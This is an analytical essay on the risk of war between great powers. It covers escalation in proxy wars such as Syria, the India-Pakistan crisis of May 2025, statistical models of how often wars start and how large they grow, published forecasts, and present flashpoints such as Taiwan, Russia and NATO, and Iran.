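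Aid of this kind also makes civil wars longer. In Fearon's model, the range of acceptable deals halves if foreign backers pay half of both sides' costs of fighting. Neither side can win outright, because an increase in aid to one side brings a matching increase to the other. Withdrawal is also hard because "the opponent has a say about what transpires," as Anderson put it in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Conflict Management*.

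The thesis tests the argument on all civil wars fought between 1975 and 2009 and on detailed studies of Angola and Afghanistan. The Angolan case supports it only in part. The rival powers had largely stopped competing there by 1991, when the two Angolan sides signed a peace agreement, but the Angolans went back to war in 1992 and fought for most of the next decade.

Cautious outside backing makes a civil war less likely to escalate into a great-power war in a given year, but it also prolongs the war, which leaves more time for escalation. If it halved the yearly chance of escalation but made the war last three times as long, the total chance would be about one and a half times as high. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger. According to a 2025 review of *Wars Without End* in *Ethics & International Affairs*, competing interventions were comparatively rare for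 about two decades after the Cold War, which means much of the evidence comes from the Cold War itself, when there were only two superpowers.

### American and Russian forces in Syria

Syria is the best recent test, because both American and Russian forces fought there. Russia began bombing in September 2015 to save the government of Bashar al-Assad. The United States was arming some of the rebels Russia bombed, and it led a coalition against the Islamic State, a jihadist group that held much of eastern Syria. American special forces worked there with the Syrian Democratic Forces, a militia led mostly by Kurds.

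In October 2015 the American and Russian militaries agreed on rules for keeping their aircraft apart over Syria and opened a telephone line between their headquarters. They later treated the Euphrates River as a rough boundary. When an American jet shot down a Syrian one in June 2017, Russia said it was suspending the arrangement and would track coalition aircraft west of the river as targets, but the calls soon resumed.

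On 7 February 2018, about 500 pro-government fighters in Syria advanced on a militia base near the town of Khasham, east of the Euphrates, where some 30 American soldiers were stationed. Many of the attackers were Russians who worked for the Wagner Group, a private military company with close ties to the Russian state. American officers had watched the force gather and had called their Russian counterparts, who said the fighters were not theirs. After the attackers opened fire, the Americans hit them with artillery, helicopters, drones and bombers for about three hours. No Americans died, and the American military estimated that 200 to 300 attackers did. Russia's foreign ministry first said that perhaps five Russian citizens had died, and later that several dozen had been killed or injured.

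Russia did not retaliate, partly because its officers had already disowned the attackers. This allowed the United States to destroy the force without attacking Russia, and President Vladimir Putin to ignore the deaths without appearing to back down. Carson's account of the Korean air war closely fits Khasham, except that journalists and the fighters' relatives exposed much of what happened at Khasham within days.

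But the telephone line did not prevent the battle. The Russian officers' denial limited the consequences, but it also removed a reason for the Americans to hold their fire. We do not know whether the officers were lying, had lost control of Wagner or expected the attack to succeed. If regular Russian soldiers had been in the column, the call might have stopped the fight, or the bombardment might have started a much more dangerous one. By the time Assad's government fell in December 2024, American and Russian forces had both been in Syria for nine years without a battle between their regular troops.

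### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan are not great powers in the sense used here, but both have nuclear weapons and fought each other openly. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended a 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan said diverting the water would be an act of war.

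Clary reconstructs the fighting from official statements, satellite images and debris. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, using cruise missiles, guided artillery shells and drones. Two of the sites were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Indian officials stressed that the strikes had avoided military targets. Pakistani forces shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, although no piloted aircraft from either country appears to have crossed the border.

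India's restraint may have contributed to those losses. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026), by Sushant Singh, cites an Indian naval attaché who said political leaders had forbidden the air force to hit military targets. Pakistan's air defences were therefore intact when the strikes began. According to Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer at the time, the military chiefs had planned to use only drones, loitering munitions and artillery that night. They needed the air force when ministers added a target beyond the range of those weapons.

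Over the next two days, the two sides fought mainly with drones. India said Pakistan had sent drones, many of them cheap models, against 15 places on the night of 7 May. The cheap ones may have been meant to confuse radars and reveal the position of air defences. India responded with Israeli-made loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a radar and then dive into it. Drones put no pilots at risk and do little damage individually, so they can look like a mild response. But each radar India destroyed left Pakistan more exposed to a larger attack.

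Pakistan publicly denied having sent any drones before the final night. As a result, many Pakistanis saw India's response as a fresh attack. Some members of the Pakistani elite privately complained that their government should already have hit back. Carson argues that concealment calms the public, but here it seems to have made people angrier.

In the early hours of 10 May 2025, India hit at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan airbase near Pakistan's capital. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones, with little visible effect. Clary puts total deaths at fewer than 200. Most may have come from fighting along the dividing line in Kashmir, mainly with mortars, artillery and small arms. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026) calls the crisis the most severe confrontation between the two countries since their 1971 war. The Kargil war killed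 more people, but the 2025 strikes reached much farther into both countries.

### How the fighting stopped

On 8 May the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". A day later, after what CNN described as alarming intelligence, Vance phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. The content of the intelligence remains unknown, but the call came before the heaviest strikes. Early on 10 May Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, who apparently agreed to a ceasefire in that call or one soon afterwards.

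The Indian and Pakistani armies arranged the ceasefire over their own hotline. Indian officials say a Pakistani general first called at 9.15 a.m. Indian time, when his Indian counterpart was in a meeting. The two generals spoke at 1.15 p.m. and agreed on the ceasefire at 3.30 p.m.

India says that Pakistan asked for the ceasefire and that the two countries agreed on it directly. In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), Chauhan says India had further waves of strikes ready. Pakistan credits American mediation. The accounts conflict less than either government admits, since Rubio could have persuaded Pakistan's leaders to ask for the ceasefire.

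The two sides also disagree about aircraft losses. Pakistan first claimed to have shot down five, then six, and now eight, according to Pakistan Link's *India's Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026). President Donald Trump said in July 2026 that 11 jets had gone down but did not say whose, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Claims 11 Jets Were Downed in India-Pakistan Conflict Last Year* (2026). Clary found evidence for up to four Indian losses.

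Poor information may have helped end the fighting. Munir and Rubio spoke before Pakistan could have known how little damage its missiles had done, and Chauhan thinks Pakistan sought a ceasefire because its leaders believed the strikes had worked. Each government could tell its public that it had won. These claims made it easier to stop fighting, though McClafferty reports no evidence that they were decisive.

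### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear deterrence may have both limited the fighting of May 2025 and encouraged it. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, smaller attacks look safer. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this possibility in 1965, and scholars now call it the stability-instability paradox.

In the bargaining example, once the losses from a war would exceed the value of the whole territory, B would rather lose a village than fight a war to recover it. A can therefore seize the village and leave B to decide whether to escalate. B can launch a raid in return by the same reasoning. Each attack is safe only if the other side sees it as small, and neither side can be certain how large an attack the other will tolerate.

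McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers, and concluded that the crisis followed this pattern at a higher level of violence than before. After an attack in 2016, India sent soldiers on a raid just across the line in Kashmir. In 2019 it bombed a site inside Pakistan, and in 2025 it fired missiles deep into the country. One interviewee said the next confrontation "will not start from zero". After the 2025 strikes, Modi promised to answer any terrorist attack with force and not to tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

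Three crises are a small sample, though, and better missiles or domestic politics could also explain why each was worse than the last. Most Pakistani experts reject the theory as a description of their country's policy. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons against a large conventional attack so that India will believe any conventional fighting could turn nuclear. India kept its ground forces from threatening an invasion in 2025, so the threat may have deterred the largest attacks but not missile strikes. Both governments now believe the crisis proved them right, which could lead each to take larger risks next time.

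### How far does the record reassure?

People who take the claim seriously reply that the record since 1945 is a single run of history and includes wars that nearly spread. We can use 300 as a round number for the conflicts and count Korea as the only one that became a great-power war. If every conflict had carried the same independent risk of becoming one, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that risk would run from about one in 12,000 to one in 54. The risks were plainly not equal, since a war in Syria is more dangerous than a small rebellion that no outsider notices. Counting only the wars in which great powers backed opposite sides would be fairer, but it would leave far fewer cases and even more uncertainty.

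The near misses include the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. When Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested that he might send troops on his own to enforce it. The United States put its forces around the world on higher alert, and the Soviet Union did not send the troops. Another near miss came in June 1999, at the end of the war in Kosovo, when Russian soldiers reached Pristina airport before NATO did. NATO's American commander, Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runway, but the British general in Kosovo, Mike Jackson, refused to risk a fight with the Russians.

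Near misses like these are hard to interpret because they can show that the restraints worked or that they almost failed. In 1973 Soviet leaders had good reasons of their own to stay out. Even if Jackson had obeyed, the Russians might not have fired. A near miss is evidence of danger mainly when the outcome depended on luck or on one person's judgement.

The reply is more persuasive about what restraint requires. Leaders need time. On 10 May 2025, more than six hours passed between the first Pakistani call and the ceasefire. Leaders who had to answer a missile within minutes, or who trusted software to decide faster, might not have waited. Leaders also need to know what their own weapons have hit. In 2025 there were rumours that India had struck Kirana Hills, a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India's air force denied this, and Clary found almost no evidence for it. But The Week's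 *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Chauhan said an Indian loitering munition might have hit the hills by accident after failing to find a radar. Pakistan rejects this and says no strategic site was damaged, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). If Chauhan is right, India may have hit a nuclear site without knowing it, during the most dangerous night of the crisis. That is close to the inadvertent escalation Posen feared, though Pakistan did not respond as his argument would predict.

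Rivals also find it harder to keep their dealings secret than they did in 1951. Videos of crashed Indian aircraft spread online almost at once, and newspapers used commercial satellite images to check the damage to airbases. An air war between great powers would be unlikely to stay secret for two years today. Governments can still talk privately, as the hotline showed, but they are less able to deny that a clash took place.

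These points justify some doubt about whether local wars will keep staying local, but they do not show that a great-power war is likely. Leaders have so far managed to adapt. India and Pakistan, for example, stopped fighting within four days amid false reports and faked videos. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* urges caution about both governments' later claims that they had kept the risks under control, and the Kirana Hills dispute supports that caution. The record is most reassuring for wars in which great powers only send weapons, because there have been many of them. It is much less reassuring for wars in which great powers' own forces operate close together, because Syria is one of the few where that has gone on for long.

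## How likely is a great-power war, and how large could it become?

A forecast of great-power war has to account for both how often wars start and how large they become. Nuclear weapons may have made war between great powers rarer but the next one far deadlier, so a long peace does not by itself mean the danger has fallen.

### How often wars start

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new one started every 1.91 years on average. In the 1940s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars start at random and at a constant rate, and Clauset found that the gaps between the 95 wars are consistent with this pattern. If Richardson was right, a decade without a new war makes one neither more nor less likely in the next decade.

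Wars among the leading powers are much rarer. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two a century over the past five hundred years, which implies a chance of about 2 per cent in any one year. If that chance had stayed constant, the probability of avoiding such a war from 1945 to 2026 would be about 19 per cent (0.98^81), so avoiding one would have been lucky but not astonishing.

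### How large they become

Half of the 95 wars killed fewer than about 8,000 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Statisticians describe such data as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. Clauset found that the larger wars fit a simple formula, a power law:

P(deaths above *x*) = (*x* / *x*min)^−(*α* − 1)

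Here *x*min, the size above which the formula applies, is 7,061 battle deaths, and 51 of the 95 wars were at least that large. The exponent *α* determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, and Clauset estimates it at 1.53, give or take 0.07. For a war above *x*min, the chance of passing 10 million deaths is therefore (10,000,000 / 7,061)^−0.53, or about 2 per cent, and one of the 51 wars did pass that number.

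With this exponent, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see one short person after another and might conclude that giants had died out.

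At the historical rate, about 52 wars would start in a century and about 28 would pass the threshold. Each of those 28 would have a 1.6 per cent chance of matching the Second World War, so the chance of at least one such war would be about 37 per cent. To allow for uncertainty about the exponent, Clauset refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and got 43 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the process behind wars has not changed since 1823 and that the size of one war does not affect the size of the next. It also ignores who is fighting, so a border war between two small states gets the same chance of killing 10 million people as a war between China and the United States. Few people believe those chances are equal, so the 43 per cent figure is more useful for showing how little the long peace proves than as a forecast for this century.

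### How a war grows

A war could become very large by starting large, lasting a long time or escalating. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths from 299 civil wars and 22 wars between states, fought between 1946 and 2008, and found that escalation mattered most. In each further year of fighting, a conflict had about a 10 per cent chance of roughly doubling its yearly deaths and a 1 per cent chance of multiplying them by ten or more.

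Civil wars that killed more than about 500 people a year tended to become less deadly the following year. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states, perhaps because governments can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. They suggest that foreign support could weaken the tendency in civil wars, though they did not test this. Their example is Greece, a country of 7.4 million, where 154,000 people died in battle from 1946 to 1949. If they are right, the civil wars that great powers enter are also the most likely to keep growing, which would strengthen the claim about unresolved conflicts.

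The study's evidence on wars between states is also thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars. Reproducing the sizes of these wars required assuming that each started 20 times larger than a civil war, escalated twice as fast and had no brake on its escalation. The simulated wars then closely matched the historical ones. This makes the explanation plausible, but other assumptions could produce the same match.

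### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has fallen over the centuries. He calls the period since the Second World War the "Long Peace", according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, fewer people now die in battle, both in total and as a share of the world's population, and Pinker credits democracy, trade and a growing belief that war is illegitimate.

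Clauset tested whether the Long Peace could be due to chance. A war with more than 26,625 battle deaths began every 2.7 years on average between 1914 and 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed. About 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as calm as the one after 1940, and about 11 per cent contained a period as violent as the one that spanned the two world wars.

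On this test, the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might detect a trend sooner. Braumoeller similarly found that wars among the leading powers would have to stay absent for 150 years. If the chance of such a war is 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long is about 5 per cent. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller attributed the apparent decline in war to luck and concluded that wars escalate in the same way as before. Braumoeller told the Mershon Center that this lack of change was very frightening.

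The tests do not support so strong a conclusion. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* points out that Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted one power law to the wars before 1945 and another to those after it, failed to show that the two differed, and took this as a sign of continuity. But there have been so few large wars that the risk could have fallen substantially without such a test detecting it. Clauset accepts that the small sample is probably part of the reason the test needs another century of data, and claims only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic.

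Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, used the same data in 2018 and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Hjort searched for the date that best divided the 51 largest wars into two groups and found February 1965, when the main dataset starts its entry for the Vietnam War. The exponent was 1.45 for the earlier wars and 1.93 for the later ones. The difference looks small but has a large effect on the chance of an enormous war:

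| Chance that a war past 7,061 battle deaths also passes | One exponent for all wars (1.53) | Wars before 1965 (1.45) | Wars from 1965 (1.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 million | 7% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 million | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

A standard test puts the probability that chance alone would produce such a large difference at 7 in 1,000. But Hjort chose the dividing date because the difference was greatest there, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Only 14 wars fall in the later group, and the range of plausible dividing dates is very wide. A broader test for any change over time was not statistically significant.

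Other researchers have found different dates. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found that the pattern had changed more than once, beginning in the nineteenth century. The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) reports that the world had become more peaceful in the previous 30 years. Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, found breaks at 1913 and 1946 in data that also include civil and colonial wars. They had set their program to favour breaks near 1914 and 1939 and to require stronger evidence for any others. A standard method without that setting found several more breaks, so their result shows that the world wars stand out but is weak evidence against other breaks.

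*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds data on how often books used words such as "anti-war", an idea from Pinker. The paper assumes that attitudes and battle deaths changed at the same moment, which is hard to justify.

Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure battle deaths as a share of the world's population. Hjort found that this share has fallen significantly, and thinks losing a million people is worse for a world of one billion than for a world of ten billion. Clauset objects that this measure treats a war in Yemen as though it should become more violent whenever Canada's population grows. Hjort's measure is the better guide to one person's risk of dying in battle, but Clauset's objection seems right when estimating how large the next war could be.

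Researchers agree more about wars between great powers. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that these wars have become less common since 1945 but that war in general may not have. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) traces great-power wars in Western Europe back to 1495 and finds that they were becoming rarer well before 1945, so nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation. This trend is reassuring about France and Germany, but it is less relevant to the rivalries among China, Russia and the United States, which are the ones that matter for a global war today.

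The battle-death records that Clauset, Hjort, and Jacobs and Chen used end by 2007, so none of their tests includes the war between Russia and Ukraine. Battle deaths in that war in 2025 alone were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

### What forecasters estimate

The *Great power conflict report* (2021) from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated a one-in-three chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War over the next hundred years. This figure is often repeated, sometimes wrongly as the chance of any great-power war this century. It is a weighted average of three models: one with two major wars a century, a heavy-tailed model like Clauset's, and one in which the risk fell after 1945. Founders Pledge chose the weights by judgement.

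*Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also puts the chance at one in three, but for a war of any size between great powers before 2050. Stephen Clare worked on both publications, so their estimates are not independent. The profile also quotes Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions.

| Source and date | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
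| Founders Pledge, 2021 | A war as large as the Second World War, or larger, within 100 years | About 1 in 3 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | Any war between great powers before 2050 | About 1 in 3 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | A major great-power war by 2100 | 45% |
| Metaculus, March 2023 | A third world war before 2050, with over 10 million deaths | 20% |
| Metaculus, March 2023 | A thermonuclear war by 2070 | 11% |
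| Metaculus, June 2023 | War between the United States and China before 2035 | 17% |
| Metaculus, June 2023 | War between China and India before 2035 | 19% |
| Metaculus, June 2023 | War between the United States and Russia before 2050, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 20% |

The 45 per cent figure allows for both views in the dispute about decline. Clare began with 65 per cent confidence that the risk was still 2 per cent a year and 35 per cent that it had fallen after 1945. An unchanged risk would have produced 77 years of peace only about one time in five, compared with almost three times in four for a risk of around 0.4 per cent a year. Taking the long peace into account therefore lowers confidence in an unchanged risk to about 35 per cent and raises confidence in a decline to about 65 per cent. Applying both risks with these new weights to the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 gives 45 per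 cent. Starting with 80 per cent confidence in an unchanged risk would give 55 per cent, so the result depends less on the starting point than one might expect.

According to the profile, a 45 per cent risk by 2100 implies about 22 per cent by 2050 if the risk is constant over time. Its own estimate for 2050 is higher, at one in three, because it includes a judgement about present tensions and the effects of AI. The lower number better suits readers who do not share that judgement.

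The Metaculus forecasts predate the wars of 2025, so they may be too low or too high for 2026. They also define war differently. Another Metaculus question counted a war between any two of the ten largest military spenders, and could count one with only a few hundred casualties. Forecasters placed half their probability before 2048. Surveys of experts are scarce. The one 80,000 Hours cites had slightly more pessimistic results than Metaculus, but 80,000 Hours warns against relying on it much.

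### Could a war end civilisation?

80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that war in the next century will directly cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or lasting damage to humanity's prospects.

The low end, 0.025 per cent, is the sum of the risks from five dangers. The organisation had estimated a 0.01 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons over a century and attributed half of it, 0.005 per cent, to escalation in a major war. Without making separate estimates, it then assumed the same figure for each of four other dangers: conventional fighting, biological weapons, AI and weapons nobody has yet invented.

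The high end of the range starts from Braumoeller's model, in which any given war has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing everyone. Over fifty wars in a century, that chance would add up to about 1.5 per cent. The profile treats this as too high and uses 1 per cent instead. It then doubles both ends of the range, on the guess that collapse and other lasting damage short of extinction are about as great a risk as extinction.

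Extending Clauset's power law to 8 billion deaths gives a probability of about one in 3,000 per war, almost the same as Braumoeller's model. But the largest war in the data killed fewer than 17 million people in battle, so this estimate assumes the formula holds for wars almost 500 times larger. Armies would struggle to reach everyone on Earth, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop long before then. On the other hand, the data exclude most civilian deaths and include wars fought with cannon and horses, so the estimate could also be too low. Given this uncertainty, a range as wide as 0.05 to 2 per cent is reasonable, and its midpoint is no more reliable than other values in the range.

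### War as a risk factor

Great-power conflict could also make other catastrophes more likely. Founders Pledge describes five ways such conflict could lead to disaster: states fail to cooperate against a shared danger, a new technology goes wrong, a nuclear war breaks out, a totalitarian government gains permanent power, or a war leaves the survivors too weak to withstand the next disaster. It estimates that most of the danger comes from failed cooperation and new technology, neither of which requires a war.

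During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals because they feared each other, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. In 2022, China broke off climate talks with the United States over Taiwan.

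This indirect effect could matter more than the direct one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century is 5 per cent if the great powers cooperate and 8 per cent if they are bitter rivals, and that the two situations are equally likely. Preventing the rivalry would lower the average risk from 6.5 to 5 per cent. That reduction of 1.5 percentage points is close to the top of the 80,000 Hours range for all the direct effects of war.

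Nobody has measured the real difference. Tension can also lead states to invest in defences, and rivals that try different policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. Even people who accept the argument may prefer to work on a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe. 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a risk of that kind by the same amount.

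An unresolved dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, can add to the danger indirectly by hindering cooperation for decades without causing a war. Settling it would reduce the danger even if the dispute was never going to lead to fighting.

### The share that comes from unresolved conflicts

None of these estimates shows how much of the risk comes from unresolved conflicts. The statistical models treat every war as a random draw, whatever it was about. The Metaculus questions cover whether two countries will fight, but not what will start the war. Forecasters have estimated something like the product *N* × *p* × *q*, together with any wars that arise without an old dispute, but they have not estimated the three factors separately.

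Historical research gives only a rough idea of how much old disputes contribute to the risk of great-power war. Enduring rivalries contained about half of the wars from 1816 to 1992, which suggests that the contribution is substantial. But many of those wars were between smaller states, and settling a dispute does not always end a rivalry. If China and the United States settled their dispute over Taiwan, they would still compete over trade, technology and military power in Asia.

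Forecasters could narrow the uncertainty by asking paired questions, such as how likely China and the United States are to go to war by 2050 if Beijing and Taipei reach a settlement by 2035, and how likely if they do not. The difference between the two estimates would overstate the effect of a settlement, because governments that manage to agree are probably less likely to fight anyway. It would still be more useful to a peace-builder than the overall chance of a world war.

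## Which present conflicts could bring great powers into direct war?

Few of the world's disputes have great powers on opposite sides with their own forces or promises at stake. Stares's *Conflicts to Watch in 2026* gives a rough idea of how few. It reports a November 2025 survey in which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, sent a list of thirty possible crises to about 15,000 American officials, academics and other experts, of whom about 620 answered. Only four of the thirty crises involve an armed confrontation in which great powers could face each other: over Taiwan, between Russia and a NATO member, in Korea, and in the South China Sea.

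### What the Council's survey measures

The experts rated how likely each crisis was in 2026 and how much it would harm American interests. A "high" impact crisis would directly threaten American territory, a treaty ally or a vital interest, and so would probably lead to an American military response. The Council combined the two ratings to sort the crises into three tiers.

The ranking is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a world war. Experts thought a worsening of Sudan's civil war was the most likely of the thirty crises, but it ranked in the second tier because they expected it to have little effect on the United States. The first tier includes violence in the West Bank and political unrest inside the United States, neither of which sets great powers against each other.

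The experts gave a Taiwan crisis and a clash between Russia and NATO an "even chance" each. These odds are higher than the Metaculus forecast of a 17 per cent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, but they cover events that could fall short of war. The Council asked about "a severe cross-strait crisis", which could end without any fighting, and a clash on NATO's border could be a single exchange of fire. Only about 4 per cent of the people who received the survey answered it, and those who did may worry more than the rest.

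The 2026 edition, still the latest in early December 2026, is also out of date. The experts gave renewed fighting between Iran and Israel an even chance, and the question did not mention American participation. Three months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together.

The Council also asked where outside efforts might help, and 336 experts offered suggestions. When they named conflicts in which the United States had unusual influence, 112 chose Ukraine, 31 chose Taiwan and 10 chose Korea.

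### Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan comes from an unfinished civil war. In 1949 the Communists won control of mainland China, and the government they had defeated moved to Taiwan. The two sides never signed an armistice or a peace treaty, and China shelled Taiwan's outlying islands on and off until 1979. Taiwan stopped treating the Communists as rebels in 1991 and became a democracy. The two governments now disagree mainly about whether Taiwan is part of China. A 2005 Chinese law authorises force if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible.

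The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, it sells Taiwan weapons and maintains the ability to resist an attack, but it has not promised to fight. American officials have mostly kept their intentions vague to discourage both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. But as Fearon's model predicts, this leaves Chinese leaders to guess how determined the United States is, and they could guess wrong. Taiwan's chip factories give China and the United States a further stake in the island.

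There is no fighting over Taiwan at present, but Chinese forces practised blockading the island's main ports in late December 2025, soon after the United States announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. Taiwan's ruling party, which rejects China's claim to the island, gained strength in local elections on 28 November 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Elections and Voting*. Chinese leaders may conclude that they have little hope of winning Taiwan over through its own politics, though voters in local elections often care more about local issues than about China. Farley (2026) lists Taiwan first in *5 Places World War III Could Break Out in 2027* but sees no obvious reason to expect a Chinese attack that year.

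A direct clash would most likely begin with pressure short of war. For example, Chinese coastguard ships could stop merchant ships bound for Taiwan and claim to be enforcing customs rules. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so its government would soon need help. If American warships then escorted tankers to Taiwan, Chinese captains would have to let them pass or use force.

An invasion is less likely but would be more dangerous from the start. If Chinese commanders expected the United States to fight, they would want to destroy American aircraft on the ground in Japan and Guam. But that attack would bring in a country that might have stayed out. American commanders would want to hit missile launchers on the Chinese mainland. Some of these launchers carry the DF-26, which can take a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the strikes could lead to the inadvertent escalation that Posen described.

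Several things discourage China from invading Taiwan. Its army would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea under fire and then supply itself on a hostile island. The United States could cut off much of the oil China imports by sea, and a failed invasion might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has also removed many senior commanders, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's top general. This upheaval probably makes a planned attack less likely for a few years, but it does less to prevent an accident at sea. Officers who fear for their careers may also be slower to tell Xi when something has gone wrong.

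### Russia, Ukraine and NATO's border

Russia, a great power, is already fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine, and its rivals are arming Ukraine. Russia has claimed Crimea as its own territory since 2014 and four other Ukrainian regions since 2022. Ukraine does not recognise these claims and wants guarantees against another attack. In December 2026 Farley saw no clear sign of an end to the war and thought both sides were caught in a cycle of escalation. Attacks on ports that summer fit this description. According to Werz, in *Hunger Warfare and a Fertilizer Crisis Are Straining Global Food Supplies*, Russia attacked cargo ships in the port of Odesa in late July, and Ukraine responded with missile strikes that damaged two grain terminals in the Russian port of Novorossiysk.

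The United States and its allies have armed Ukraine but, unlike with each other, have never promised to fight for it. Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, although each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", so a small incident would not automatically commit the United States to war.

There have been several such incidents:

- On 29 September 2022 a Russian pilot fired a missile at a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea, apparently after misunderstanding a ground controller. The missile missed. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that it was a technical fault.
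- In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Some early reports blamed Russia, but within a day Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.
- In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Nine days later, three Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace.

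The governments involved contained all of these incidents. Britain's response in 2022 resembles the quiet cooperation Carson found in the Korean air war. In the Polish case, a day's delay mattered because an immediate response would have punished Russia for a missile it had not fired. But the outcome over the Black Sea depended on a missile missing its target. If it had hit, as many as 30 British crew might have died, and the two governments could hardly have kept the incident quiet. Stares says the Council added a clash between Russia and NATO to its list because Russian provocations became more frequent in 2025.

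A direct war would most likely start with an incident of this kind that killed many people, followed by a NATO attack on the base the drones or aircraft came from. Russia has strong reasons to avoid such a war. Most of its army is fighting in Ukraine, NATO's conventional forces are stronger than its own, and both sides have nuclear weapons.

A ceasefire would end the drone and missile attacks that sometimes stray over the border, but it would also free Russian troops for use elsewhere and might put Western troops in Ukraine. In January 2026, Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send forces there after a ceasefire. President Vladimir Putin had already said that Russia would treat foreign troops as legitimate targets. If the fighting resumed after they arrived, those troops could be caught in it. Peace-builders would have to weigh that danger against the protection the troops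 would give Ukraine, without which the ceasefire might not last.

### The war with Iran

The United States is also fighting Iran, but no other great power is fighting on Iran's side. The two countries have quarrelled for decades over Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and its support for armed groups hostile to Israel. In June 2025 Israel fought Iran for twelve days, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

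On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They said they wanted to change the regime and hit Iran's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against every Gulf state, aiming at American facilities, oil and gas sites, ports, airports and residential areas. The conflict monitor ACLED's *Middle East Overview* (2026) counted at least 41 deaths in the Gulf states by 8 April. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, joined the war on 28 March by firing missiles at Israel.

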